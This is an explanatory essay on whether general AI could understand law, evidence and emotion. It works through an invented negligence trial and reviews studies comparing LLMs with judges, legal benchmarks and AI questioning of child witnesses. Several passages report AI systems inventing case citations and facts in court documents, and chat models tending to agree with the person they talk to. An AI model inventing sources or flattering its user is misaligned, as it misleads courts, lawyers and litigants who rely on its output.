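# Could a general AI understand law, facts and human emotion, and when?

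## What would it mean for a machine to understand law, facts and emotion?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. The systems people now measure against that idea are mostly large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When people ask how far such systems can go in law, a common answer is that no AI will soon be able to understand law, evidence and people's feelings together, but one could eventually. Whether that answer is right depends a good deal on what its words mean, especially "understand", which is the hardest to define.

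### How general is general?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, one of the framework's co-authors, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures ten equally weighted abilities with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects definitions like these and rejects most of them, arguing that human thinking is not very general and that "cognitive" tasks leave out physical ones such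 as walking. Judging involves little physical work, so the level of ability a definition requires matters more here than whether it includes physical tasks.

Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory and social cognition, which is the ability to interpret social information and respond to it appropriately. They propose to compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that scored above the median on all ten would match at least half of those adults in every faculty. That would not show that the system could run a trial, because most of those adults could not. So a machine might count as AGI on one definition and still fall short of a competent judge. A system might also do a judge's work well but not count as AGI because of gaps in other abilities.

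Judging is the usual test case because it requires all three abilities in a single decision. A tax adviser can know the law without ever having to decide who is lying, and a good therapist may know no law. A trial judge has to work out what happened, decide how the law applies, deal with frightened or angry people, and give reasons that the losing side can challenge.

### A trial, worked through

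In an invented case, a bakery's delivery rider reverses an electric cargo tricycle out of a loading bay into a lane late on a December afternoon and knocks down a Mrs Pell. She breaks her wrist and has since been afraid to walk alone. She sues the bakery for negligence, so she has to show that the rider took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused her harm. A florist across the lane testifies that the rider came out fast and never looked. The bakery's loader, who was standing in the bay, testifies that the rider stopped, looked and rang his bell, and that Mrs Pell had her eyes on her phone. Under a local by-law, no vehicle may reverse into the lane without a second person to guide it. Both sides agree that nobody was guiding the tricycle. In this court, a breach of the by-law is enough to establish fault.

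Mrs Pell gives evidence badly. She weeps, loses her thread, and puts the accident half an hour later than in her first statement. She is sure there was no bell, but ten minutes later she is unsure.

The judge's first job is to decide what happened from documents, testimony and other evidence, which is called fact-finding. In a civil case the judge only needs to find one account more likely than the other. Either the florist or the loader could be wrong without lying. The florist has no stake in the result, but she stood forty metres away in failing light. The loader was close by, but the bakery pays his wages.

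The law determines how much their disagreement matters. If the tricycle is a "vehicle" under the by-law, the missing guide settles who was at fault, and the dispute over the bell matters only in deciding whether Mrs Pell was partly to blame. If it is not a vehicle, the judge has to decide whether the rider took reasonable care, which depends on the bell, the speed, the light and how many people are usually in the lane at that hour. A judge who had not yet considered the by-law would not know what to ask the florist.

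Applying the law also depends on knowing the facts. To decide whether the by-law covers this tricycle, we need to know such things as its weight, its speed in reverse and how much the rider can see past the cargo box. If the box blocks his view completely, a guide would provide the protection the by-law was meant to ensure.

Both require an understanding of people. Mrs Pell's confusion about the time may be a sign that she is making things up, or she may be honest but frightened and forgetful. A judge who mistakes distress for dishonesty, or who believes her because she is crying, will get the facts wrong. A machine that misread witnesses would make the same mistakes, even if it knew the law perfectly. The law also limits what her feelings can prove. Her fear of walking alone adds to her compensation if it is genuine and the accident caused it, but pity for her is not evidence that the rider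 failed to look. Deciding whether the rider took "reasonable care" also requires knowledge of people, because it depends on how a pedestrian in a dark lane is likely to react to a bell behind her.

### Rules, standards and the judge's room to move

The by-law is a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, while the duty of reasonable care is a standard, which leaves the answer to judgment in the case. Waldron (2015), in *How to Do Things with Standards*, illustrates the difference with the stock examples of a speed limit and a requirement that drivers take reasonable care. In his account, a lawmaker who sets a rule has already made all the value judgments, while one who sets a standard leaves some of them to the people who apply it, in the street or in the courtroom. Rules are a little arbitrary at the boundary, as when the United States requires a president to be thirty-five rather than thirty-four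 and a half. It is hard to predict how standards will be applied, because members of the same society disagree about what is "cruel" or "excessive".

A dispute between two American judges shows the choice in a setting close to Mrs Pell's. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), an introduction for law students, quotes the legal scholar Pierre Schlag on what a driver must do at an unguarded railway crossing. Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted a rule that drivers must stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo wanted a standard of reasonable caution, because he could describe crossings where stopping to look would be unwise. To apply Holmes's rule, a machine would need to establish one or two plain facts. To apply Cardozo's standard, it would also need to know something about trains, sightlines and drivers, and to judge what it is fair to expect of a driver.

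Rules need interpretation too. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates are. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. The bakery's tricycle is in the penumbra, where the words alone do not decide the case. Hart later called this uncertainty at the edges of a legal term "open texture".

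Hart's American opponent Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the core cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that one can never tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. If he was right, a machine would need to understand what rules are for, even in easy cases, rather than just match words to definitions. An LLM may be able to do this, since its training text contains a great deal about why parks exclude traffic, but whether it can use that information needs to be tested.

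Sometimes a court does not apply a clear rule as written. Legal Theory Lexicon describes the New York case of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which the statute on wills would have allowed a murderer to inherit from his victim. The court read the statute in light of an older principle, that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and refused to let him inherit.

Legal theorists have disagreed for a century about how much of judging is like this. Formalism is the view that judges decide, or should decide, by applying legal rules. Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, defines its core more exactly as the claim that the legitimate legal reasons open to a judge justify only one outcome, on the strongest version in every case. Realism is the view that fairness, sympathy and consequences also shape decisions. A formalist expects the judge in Mrs Pell's case to settle what "vehicle"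 means and apply that meaning whatever the result. A realist suspects that a judge who feels sorry for her, and who guesses that the bakery is insured, will find that a tricycle is a vehicle. Realists find much support in the language of negligence. *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law* observes that the law's free use of "reasonable" has helped them to depict legal language as a shell for discretion.

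Hart replied that the realists, by studying difficult appeals, had overlooked the huge number of occasions on which the law is clear and nobody sues. Schauer points out that at least one leading realist, Karl Llewellyn, had conceded as much, comparing the place of litigated cases among disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. This complicates measuring a machine's legal ability, because a system could answer nearly all everyday legal questions correctly and still do badly on the doubtful cases that end up in court.

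A machine's legal rulings can also be hard to grade. An examiner can mark a ruling right or wrong if the law supports only one outcome. If it supports two, the examiner can only report how often the machine agrees with human judges, who disagree with each other. Researchers have started to test whether LLMs decide more like formalists or realists, and neither result would be a plain pass or fail.

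### Three meanings of "understand"

People who argue over whether a machine could understand Mrs Pell's case often mean different things by the word.

Understanding can be defined by performance, so that a machine understands if its work is as good as a competent person's. To test this, one could give it the files and recordings from several hundred trials and have experienced judges assess its findings and rulings without knowing where they came from. Burnell and colleagues deliberately take this approach in their framework, which covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so.

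A stricter meaning is functional understanding, the ability to use a concept correctly across new cases, whether or not the system experiences anything. The reason for this stricter meaning is an objection by the AI researcher François Chollet, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. A system whose training included a thousand reversing accidents might do well on the next one, so testing whether it has the concept requires changing the case. The tricycle could become a mobility scooter or a handcart of the same weight, the guide could be in the lane but looking at his phone, or Mrs Pell could be calm and the loader in tears. Someone who understands the by-law and the witnesses will change their answer for some of these cases, keep it for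 others, and be able to explain the difference. The gap between performance and functional understanding therefore narrows as the test cases become more varied and less like the training data.

The last meaning is conscious or felt understanding. For emotion, this means experiencing it, not only recognising, predicting or responding to it. A machine might correctly conclude that Mrs Pell is frightened and honest, and rephrase a question to help her regain her composure, without feeling anything. A human judge might also share her fear vividly and still misread why she changed her story. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, and even a perfect record in court would not settle the question.

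Performance, functional understanding and felt understanding may not be equally achievable. Performance could arrive in stages, with legal research before the assessment of witnesses and small claims before murder trials. Functional understanding comes in degrees, and evidence for it can build up or collapse as testers find new variations. Felt understanding might be impossible for a machine, or possible but undetectable, and the other two could still be achievable in either case. A machine's inability to feel would prevent it from deciding Mrs Pell's claim correctly only if correct decisions require feeling. Some legal scholars reject evaluating machines by their results, because they think a ruling from something without a mind is not a judgment, however good it is.

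### "Not soon" and "eventually"

The senior barrister D. Farrands KC made a strong form of the first half of the claim in *Artificial intelligence and litigation*, written for Australian lawyers. He held that computers were a long way from exercising discretion or judgment as people do, "and quite possibly never will", and he expected the work of the superior courts to stay beyond them for the foreseeable future. He argued partly from performance, writing that computers cannot determine normative standards such as that of the "reasonable person" over time, which can be tested. He also argued from how computers work internally. He pictured them following predetermined pathways, without intuition or imagination, even when they learn better pathways by trial and error. His figures run to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and this picture fits a program written line by line better than it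 fits an LLM.

"Not soon" is a forecast, and no one can check it unless it specifies a number of years. "The foreseeable future" has no end date, so a forecast that relies on it can never be proved wrong. The right answer may also differ between five years and twenty. Evidence about what current systems do and how fast they are improving bears directly on the forecast.

"Eventually" is a different sort of claim. Saying that such a machine could exist means only that nothing rules it out, and one might defend that by argument without knowing anything about next year's models. Saying that it will exist is a much stronger claim, because it requires that people keep trying, have the means, and solve the problem. The two claims are also independent. Someone can think, as Farrands partly does, that the machine is far off and may never come, while someone else can accept that it is possible in principle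 and expect it within five years.

Both halves also require distinguishing the capability date, when a machine able to do the work first exists, from the adoption date, when institutions let it do the work. Farrands expected computers to take on consumer disputes, small claims and some tribunal work first, partly because these cases are simpler. But he also thought that AI should always have a limited role in a robust democracy. That is an opinion about what courts should allow, and he could hold it even if a machine outperformed every judge in the country. Adoption could also come before capability, since a government short of money could hand decisions to a system that cannot make them well. If no machine is sitting as a judge in 2040, that alone will not show whether a machine could have decided Mrs Pell's claim.

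## How well do current systems reason about law?

Most tests of legal reasoning leave out the fact-finding that Mrs Pell's judge has to do. The researchers supply undisputed facts, and the model only has to work out what follows in law. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes the task easier than a trial. We would need separate evidence to know whether a machine could find the facts itself.

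### A war-crimes appeal

The most direct tests give a model a case that human judges have already decided under controlled conditions. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces the case to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. GPT-4o received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant legislation and a summary of earlier decisions, according to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends. It had to decide whether to uphold or overturn the lower court's ruling.

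The original experimenters had portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and had made the lower court's ruling either consistent or inconsistent with precedent, the earlier decisions that courts normally follow. This gave four versions of the case, a 2 x 2 design. The versions were otherwise identical, so if the rulings differ between them by more than chance, the feature that changed must be the cause. A formalist should respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant is portrayed.

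In Posner and Saran's test, GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not influenced by sympathy for the defendant, whereas sympathy influenced the federal judges and the precedent had little effect on them. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment as the judges ruled much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then rewrote their prompts to push the model towards ruling like the judges, without success, and concluded that it was a formalist judge.

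Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so a few unusual judges could have changed the result. Posner himself later described the effect of sympathy on the judges as marginal, in a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. The finding about the model is more reliable because researchers can give a model the same case as often as they like.

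### A car accident in two states

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute and a larger group of judges. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges a fictitious claim over a car accident and asked them which state's law should govern it. In some versions both parties lived in Kansas and the accident happened in Nebraska, and in others the states were reversed. The answer could affect the award, because the law sometimes seemed to require a cap on damages.

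The court hearing the claim sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also made either the plaintiff or the defendant the more sympathetic party, which brought the number of versions to eight. They gave each judge realistic papers and 50 minutes, and they registered their plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results.

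Posner and Saran put the same problem to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that GPT-5 followed the law every time, in both Wyoming and South Dakota. The judges matched it in only two of the eight versions of the problem. Overall, they followed the law in 52 per cent of their decisions, according to Computertrends, which also lists the scores of six other models. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

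| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as following the law. Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's definition, under which the correct answer was the law of the place where the accident happened in Wyoming, and the law of the state where both parties lived in South Dakota. The Wyoming answer follows directly from the rule, but the South Dakota answer assumes that a standard has only one right outcome. A shared home state is a strong reason to apply that state's law, but it need not be decisive. Posner and Saran accept this, and say that under a standard, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion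 it allows, perhaps to avoid a result that seems wrong. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota therefore means that it always agreed with the experimenters' reading of the standard.

An overall percentage can also hide how someone is deciding. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, whichever court was hearing the case, would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version, scoring 50 per cent without guessing. Some of the real judges seem to have leaned this way. In a summary published in Lutzi's legal blog post *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), the experimenters write that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. This makes it harder to tell whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. Wyoming's law differs from South Dakota's in content as well as form,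 so a judge who simply prefers the older approach will appear to be constrained by Wyoming's rule but not by South Dakota's standard.

Accounts of the judges' figures are not quite consistent. According to a journal database's summary of Klerman and Spamann, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 per cent of the time and South Dakota's standard less than half of the time. If the two groups were equal in size, an overall figure of 52 per cent would put compliance with the standard at only about 27 per cent. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap among 61 judges, yet the French article reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The two accounts probably count compliance differently. Klerman and Spamann's wording also became more cautious. Their 2021 working paper refers to "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards, while the published abstract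 calls the evidence weak at best.

GPT-5's training data may also have included the problem and a discussion of its answer, because the working paper had been public since January 2021. This possibility is an example of Chollet's objection about skill and training data. A fairer test would use a new dispute between different states, in which the parties sometimes had only a slight connection with their shared home state. If GPT-5 still applied the Wyoming rule correctly, and gave more weight to other connections under the South Dakota standard when the shared home mattered less, that would be good evidence of functional understanding.

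Even so, it would be hard to explain all of the result by memory. The weaker models probably also trained on a lot of legal text, and two of them scored no better than a judge who always followed one approach. The problem requires identifying the court, finding its rule for choosing between laws, and applying that rule to the right state. Some of the improvement from 50 to 100 per cent probably comes from following these steps more reliably.

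### Whether a judge should always follow the law

Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-5's greater accuracy made it a better or worse judge than the 61 people it outscored. Their main reason is that in the war-crimes experiment, students followed precedent more closely than experienced judges did, yet hardly anyone thinks the students were better qualified to sit in court. They suggest that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

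On the realist view, experienced judges depart from a rule when applying it would cause an injustice or a bad policy result. The Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua, in *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, quotes the 2025 paper as calling this apparent weakness of human judges a strength. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, for example, following the words of the statute would have let a murderer inherit from his victim, yet an experiment of this kind would have counted that decision as correct.

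The comparison with students proves less than it seems to. People prefer experienced judges for many reasons, including their skill with witnesses and their knowledge of how cases go wrong, and may not value their departures from the law at all. The argument also depends on those departures being wise, and the evidence for that is mixed. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages, which could reflect a sense of fairness. But a tendency to follow an older rule in a state that has abandoned it looks more like habit. The University of Chicago Law School also reports that the judges made occasional factual and legal errors in the choice-of-law experiment. A formalist would add that a driver's insurer is entitled to rely on the law as it stands, and that if a damages cap is unjust, the legislature should remove it.

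Posner and Saran suggest several reasons why models are so formalist. LLMs learn from published judgments, in which judges do not always give their real reasons. Textbooks also present an idealised picture in which judges only apply the law, which Posner calls the "official story" of law. Developers' safety training may also push models towards respecting legal rules. If so, formalism results partly from developers' choices, which they could change. The researchers' prompts failed to make GPT-4o less formalist, which suggests that prompting alone may not be enough.

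Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on a much larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in all. Each experiment used short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. People tended to give some weight to both. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

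So these models could recognise an unjust result and act on it, but they lacked a person's habit of weighing the injustice against the rule. Asking them to give reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider their sympathy for a party, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

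For Mrs Pell, the most important decision would therefore be how the model's instructions were worded, and it would be made before the trial began. Suppose the by-law clearly covered the bakery's tricycle, but the rider had reversed without a guide because he was fetching help for an injured colleague. A human judge might look for a reading of the by-law that excused him, or might apply it and reduce the consequences some other way. Katz and Zamir's evidence suggests that a model told to follow the law would tend to find the bakery at fault, while one told to be just would tend to set the by-law aside. However, all three models date from 2024 or 2025, and the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests that their limits may not be permanent.

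### Measuring accuracy when judges disagree

Unlike the Wyoming rule, criminal sentencing law usually gives a range, and competent judges choose different points within it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study linked to the University of Haifa, asked 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to pass sentence in the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Some prompts only described the task, some included examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. On this basis, the study suggests that models can sentence more accurately than people when given suitable prompts.

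This measure of accuracy favours any system that gives consistent, middling answers. The average squared distance between a set of sentences and a target equals the square of the gap between the average sentence and the target, plus the variance, which measures how widely the sentences are spread. When the target is the judges' own average, their gap is zero by definition, so their score is just their variance. A model whose sentences vary very little can therefore score as more accurate than the judges even when its average is some way off the target.

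Suppose the judges give an average sentence of eight years, with a standard deviation of three years. The average squared distance of their sentences from that eight-year target is 3², or 9. A model that gives ten and a half years every time has a squared distance of 2.5², or 6.25, so it scores as more accurate than the judges, even though its sentences are always two and a half years harsher than their average. A model that gave every defendant eight years, regardless of the case, would get a perfect score on this one.

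The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that if a model is closer than the judges to their average sentence, it is also closer to any plausible correct sentence. This is true of a model that gives exactly the judges' average. Averaging removes the spread among the judges' sentences without changing the gap between their average and the correct sentence, so the average does at least as well as a typical judge in squared distance, whatever the correct sentence is. But the claim is not true of every model that is closer to the average than the judges are. If the correct sentence in the example is five years, the judges' average squared distance from it is 3² + 3², or 18, while the model that always gives ten and a half years has a squared distance of 5.5², or just over 30.

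The judges' average can itself be wrong. For *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie ran experiments with more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. They awarded more compensation when they knew about a cap on damages, and the order in which they saw criminal cases changed their sentences. A model that matched the judges' average exactly would therefore reproduce the effects of how the questions were presented. The order of the evidence can also change models' answers, though it seems to affect newer models less.

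The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that in each case 80 per cent of judges would reach one decision and 20 per cent would reach the other. Two judges picked at random will both take the majority view in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both take the minority view in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree in 68 per cent. A system that always gives the majority answer will agree with a randomly chosen judge in 80 per cent of cases. It will therefore agree with judges more often than they agree with each other, even if the minority has the better argument in some cases.

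Researchers can get further by looking at how decisions change. Even without knowing the right sentence for a robbery, they know that it should usually be longer if the robber used a gun, and that it should not depend on whether it is entered in months or years. In Mrs Pell's case, judges might disagree about whether the bakery's rider was careless, but most would think him more careless if the lane were full of schoolchildren, and no more careless if the florist had a pleasant voice. A system that gave the same answer every time would fail this test, however close that answer was to the average. The four-version and eight-version designs already work this way, and can show that precedent changed a decision and sympathy did not, whatever the right decision was.

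Someone still has to decide which facts should matter, and lawyers disagree about some of them. For example, a formalist and a realist would mark the war-crimes experiment differently. Detailed marking schemes reduce such disagreements, but partly by settling them in advance. Posner has studied this in how law exams are marked. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that a model's marks come closer to a professor's as the marking scheme becomes more structured. A professor who writes a very exact scheme has already made many of the judgments the model would otherwise have to make.

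### Everyday legal work

Most lawyers' work involves answering questions, drafting documents and checking other people's, and law firms and universities have tested models on some of these tasks. In an early test in October 2023, the best of four models scored only 4.4 out of 10 on questions about English law set by the law firm Linklaters. In Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4, mostly because its answers were better in substance and its citations were more accurate. The firm still advised against using either of the new models it tested to give English legal advice without expert supervision. Allens, an Australian firm, similarly tested models of about the same age. The models gave high-quality answers to some questions, but their average performance varied and the firm still had concerns about reliability and citations.

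Those models are now old, and later scores are much higher. GPT-5 scored 89.22 per cent on BigLaw Bench when it came out, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025). Each task in the test has its own marking scheme, which covers qualities such as completeness and accuracy. But Harvey, which devised the test and marked the answers, sells AI products to lawyers. Its percentages are also not on the same scale as Linklaters' marks out of ten, so the two results do not show that legal ability rose from 64 to 89 per cent in a few months.

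A blind test at Stanford gives better evidence. Salinas et al. (2026) asked 16 contract-law professors for questions, then collected answers to 40 questions from the professors and from LLMs. The professors compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the answer they would rather give to a student and marked any answer that could harm the student's learning. The models' answers won 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*).

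Some of the questions involved applying the law to a short set of facts. Salinas et al. point out that a strong answer to such a question often depends on careful reasoning and on weighing competing arguments, even where the legal doctrine is settled. Other questions were about legal policy, where reasonable people want different things. The people comparing the answers taught the subject, so the result can't easily be explained by their not knowing the law.

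Preferring one answer to another is different from finding it correct. A teacher choosing an answer to give a student will value a clear and complete explanation, which models produce easily and busy professors may not. The questions also stated the facts briefly, whereas a lawyer in practice may have to find the one important clause in thousands of pages, notice that a document is missing, or realise that the client has asked the wrong question. Short answers about contract law test none of these skills, so the 75 per cent figure does not show how often a model would beat a lawyer at running a case.

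Progress on exam papers may also have slowed. Professors at the University of Maryland's law school marked final-exam answers by OpenAI's o3 on the same scale as their students' and gave it grades from B to A+. A year later the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5, and ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports no noticeable improvement. The A+ ceiling does not fully explain this result, because o3's B grades left room to improve. Professors may have marked inconsistently from year to year, or they may reward something that general improvements in models do not provide.

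AI systems still invent material, which is a problem for lawyers who use them. Courts are receiving more and more documents that cite cases that do not exist, according to the University of Chicago Law School. We cannot work out how often current models invent citations from the number of known incidents, because courts only discover the inventions that someone checks, and nobody counts the AI-assisted documents whose citations are sound. The rise may be due as much to wider use as to the models themselves.

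Even a low rate of invented citations would matter in legal work, because one document can contain many citations. If a model invented one citation in a hundred, and the errors were independent, a document with fifty citations would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation. A lawyer would still have to look up all fifty. Software can catch invented cases by checking each citation against a database, but it is harder to catch a real case cited for something the court never decided.

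Invented facts can do more damage than invented cases. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, criticised a trial judge whose order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* contained facts made up by AI. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), an article that strongly opposes lawyers' use of generative AI, quotes the ruling at length. The trial judge had removed the false statements without explaining why the order should stand without them. The appeals court also found the legal analysis very poor, and was unsure whether to blame the judge or his AI tool. One such case is weak evidence of how well the best models reason, but it shows that a fluent legal document containing false statements can get past an experienced judge.

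### Standards and new questions

When the facts are agreed and a rule gives a definite answer, the best models can apply it very reliably, and in the car-accident experiment they did so more consistently than federal judges. How well they handle standards is less clear. Farrands claimed that computers could not determine a normative standard such as that of the "reasonable person". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and the computer scientists Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel, examined whether chatbots judge reasonableness as people do. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but also showed worrying trends, and describes them overall as close but not perfect. These results count against the claim that machines cannot make such judgments, but they do not establish that a court could rely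 on chatbots to make them.

Judges have usually had to guess what ordinary people think is reasonable, because surveys are slow and expensive and a judge's own circle may not be typical. A model that predicted public opinion well could help, for example by showing a judge that most people would expect a cyclist to ring a bell before reversing. But legal scholars disagree about whether the reasonable person is the average person or someone who behaves as people should. A court could decide that reversing without looking was careless even if everyone who made deliveries to Mrs Pell's lane did it and most local people had come to accept it. On the second view, even a perfect prediction of the survey results would not tell the court whether the practice was careless.

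Models also disagree with each other where the law leaves room for different values. Lawyers have long argued about whether a contract is a promise people ought to keep or gives each side the option to pay damages instead. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, found that models take different positions on breaking contracts, and that telling them to act as a lawyer moved some in opposite directions. He argues that when a court or firm chooses a model, it therefore also chooses a philosophy of contract. Human judges disagree about this too, but a litigant can usually appeal from one judge to several others. If a whole court system used the same model, the same view of contracts would apply in every case, and the consistency that was an advantage in the sentencing study would spread any mistake. Rizner recommends checking important advice with more than one system, and suggests that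 people who expect AI to help settle their dispute could name the model in their contract.

Vague words raise a similar difficulty. The University of Chicago Law School describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds. LLMs have learned from a vast number of examples of word use, so they may be good at judging whether an ordinary speaker would call this landscaping. Hart's question about roller skates in the park is partly about ordinary usage, but the doubt in Fuller's war memorial example is about the rule's purpose.

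Nobody has tested models nearly as well on new legal questions as on settled law. The experiments with federal judges needed settled law so that the researchers could define what following the law meant. A new question has no accepted answer to compare with a model's, and if lawyers have already written about it, their writing may be in the model's training data. Researchers could use disputes that arose after a model's training ended, remove the names, and ask experienced judges to compare the model's reasoning with that of the courts. They could then change the facts to see whether the model still applied the principle it had stated. Success in the Stanford comparison gives some reason to expect good arguments in such a test, but that comparison used contract-law teaching questions, which are very different from a dispute that has divided an appeals court.

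Researchers would also need to find out whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision. Posner doubts that they are, the University of Chicago Law School reports. He also argues that judges' written reasons may not match their real ones, so the problem may not be unique to machines. Changing the facts of a case would help to expose such mismatches in both models and judges. If a model says that the tricycle is a vehicle because of its weight, but gives the same answer when the tricycle weighs almost nothing, its stated reason cannot be the whole explanation.

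## Can a machine work out what happened?

Most of the legal experiments supplied undisputed facts. If Klerman and Spamann had asked their judges to decide who caused the car accident, two judges might have awarded different sums because they believed different drivers, and nobody could have distinguished that from a disagreement about the law. Disputed facts would also have made marking harder, because an examiner has to know what happened to mark a finding of fact right or wrong, and in many real disputes nobody knows for certain.

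If the facts of Mrs Pell's claim were already settled, most of the trial would be unnecessary. Anyone who writes a summary stating that the rider reversed without looking has already chosen the florist's account over the loader's. Before writing such a sentence, a judge has to get the witnesses to tell what they know, check their accounts against the documents and each other, and decide how far to believe each witness. The judge then has to decide whether the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof, the degree of certainty the law requires. Researchers have tested AI on parts of this work, mostly one at a time.

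### Questioning witnesses

A witness's answer depends partly on the question. Children tend to give long, accurate answers to open questions such as "Tell me what happened", but a leading question such as "He hit you, didn't he?" can put a false detail into their account. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, tested whether ChatGPT could ask the better kind of question. They showed 78 children aged six to eight a film of behaviour that someone might mistake for abuse, then randomly assigned each child to ChatGPT or an untrained human interviewer. A researcher asked the child ChatGPT's questions. The researchers had made the film, so they knew which answers were true.

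The children gave ChatGPT about as much correct information as they gave the human interviewers, and less false information. ChatGPT seems to have drawn out less false information because it asked fewer questions, since the amount per question did not differ. Getting about as much correct information with fewer questions is still an advantage, because each extra question could mislead a child. The human interviewers followed up more on what the children had said. Trained specialists would have done better than these interviewers, although Sun and colleagues cite research showing that even experienced interviewers use open questions less than they should.

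The bakery's loader has a reason to protect his employer, so he would need different handling. Chat models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which would be a weakness when questioning him. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer for psychological research whose developers spent much of their effort on making it question people and withhold agreement. This suggests that designers can suppress the tendency, but the developers evaluated the interviewer only qualitatively, and their participants were describing their own experience rather than defending a position. A useful questioner in Mrs Pell's case would ask the florist how she could tell, from forty metres away, that the rider never looked, and would notice if she answered a slightly different question.

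### Checking the record

Mrs Pell put the accident half an hour later than in her first statement. An ambulance log could establish the time, and comparing it with sunset would show how dark the lane was. A system that compared every time in every document would find the discrepancy quickly, and in a case with thousands of pages it might find contradictions that a tired lawyer would miss. To be useful, though, it also has to use the right details in the judgment.

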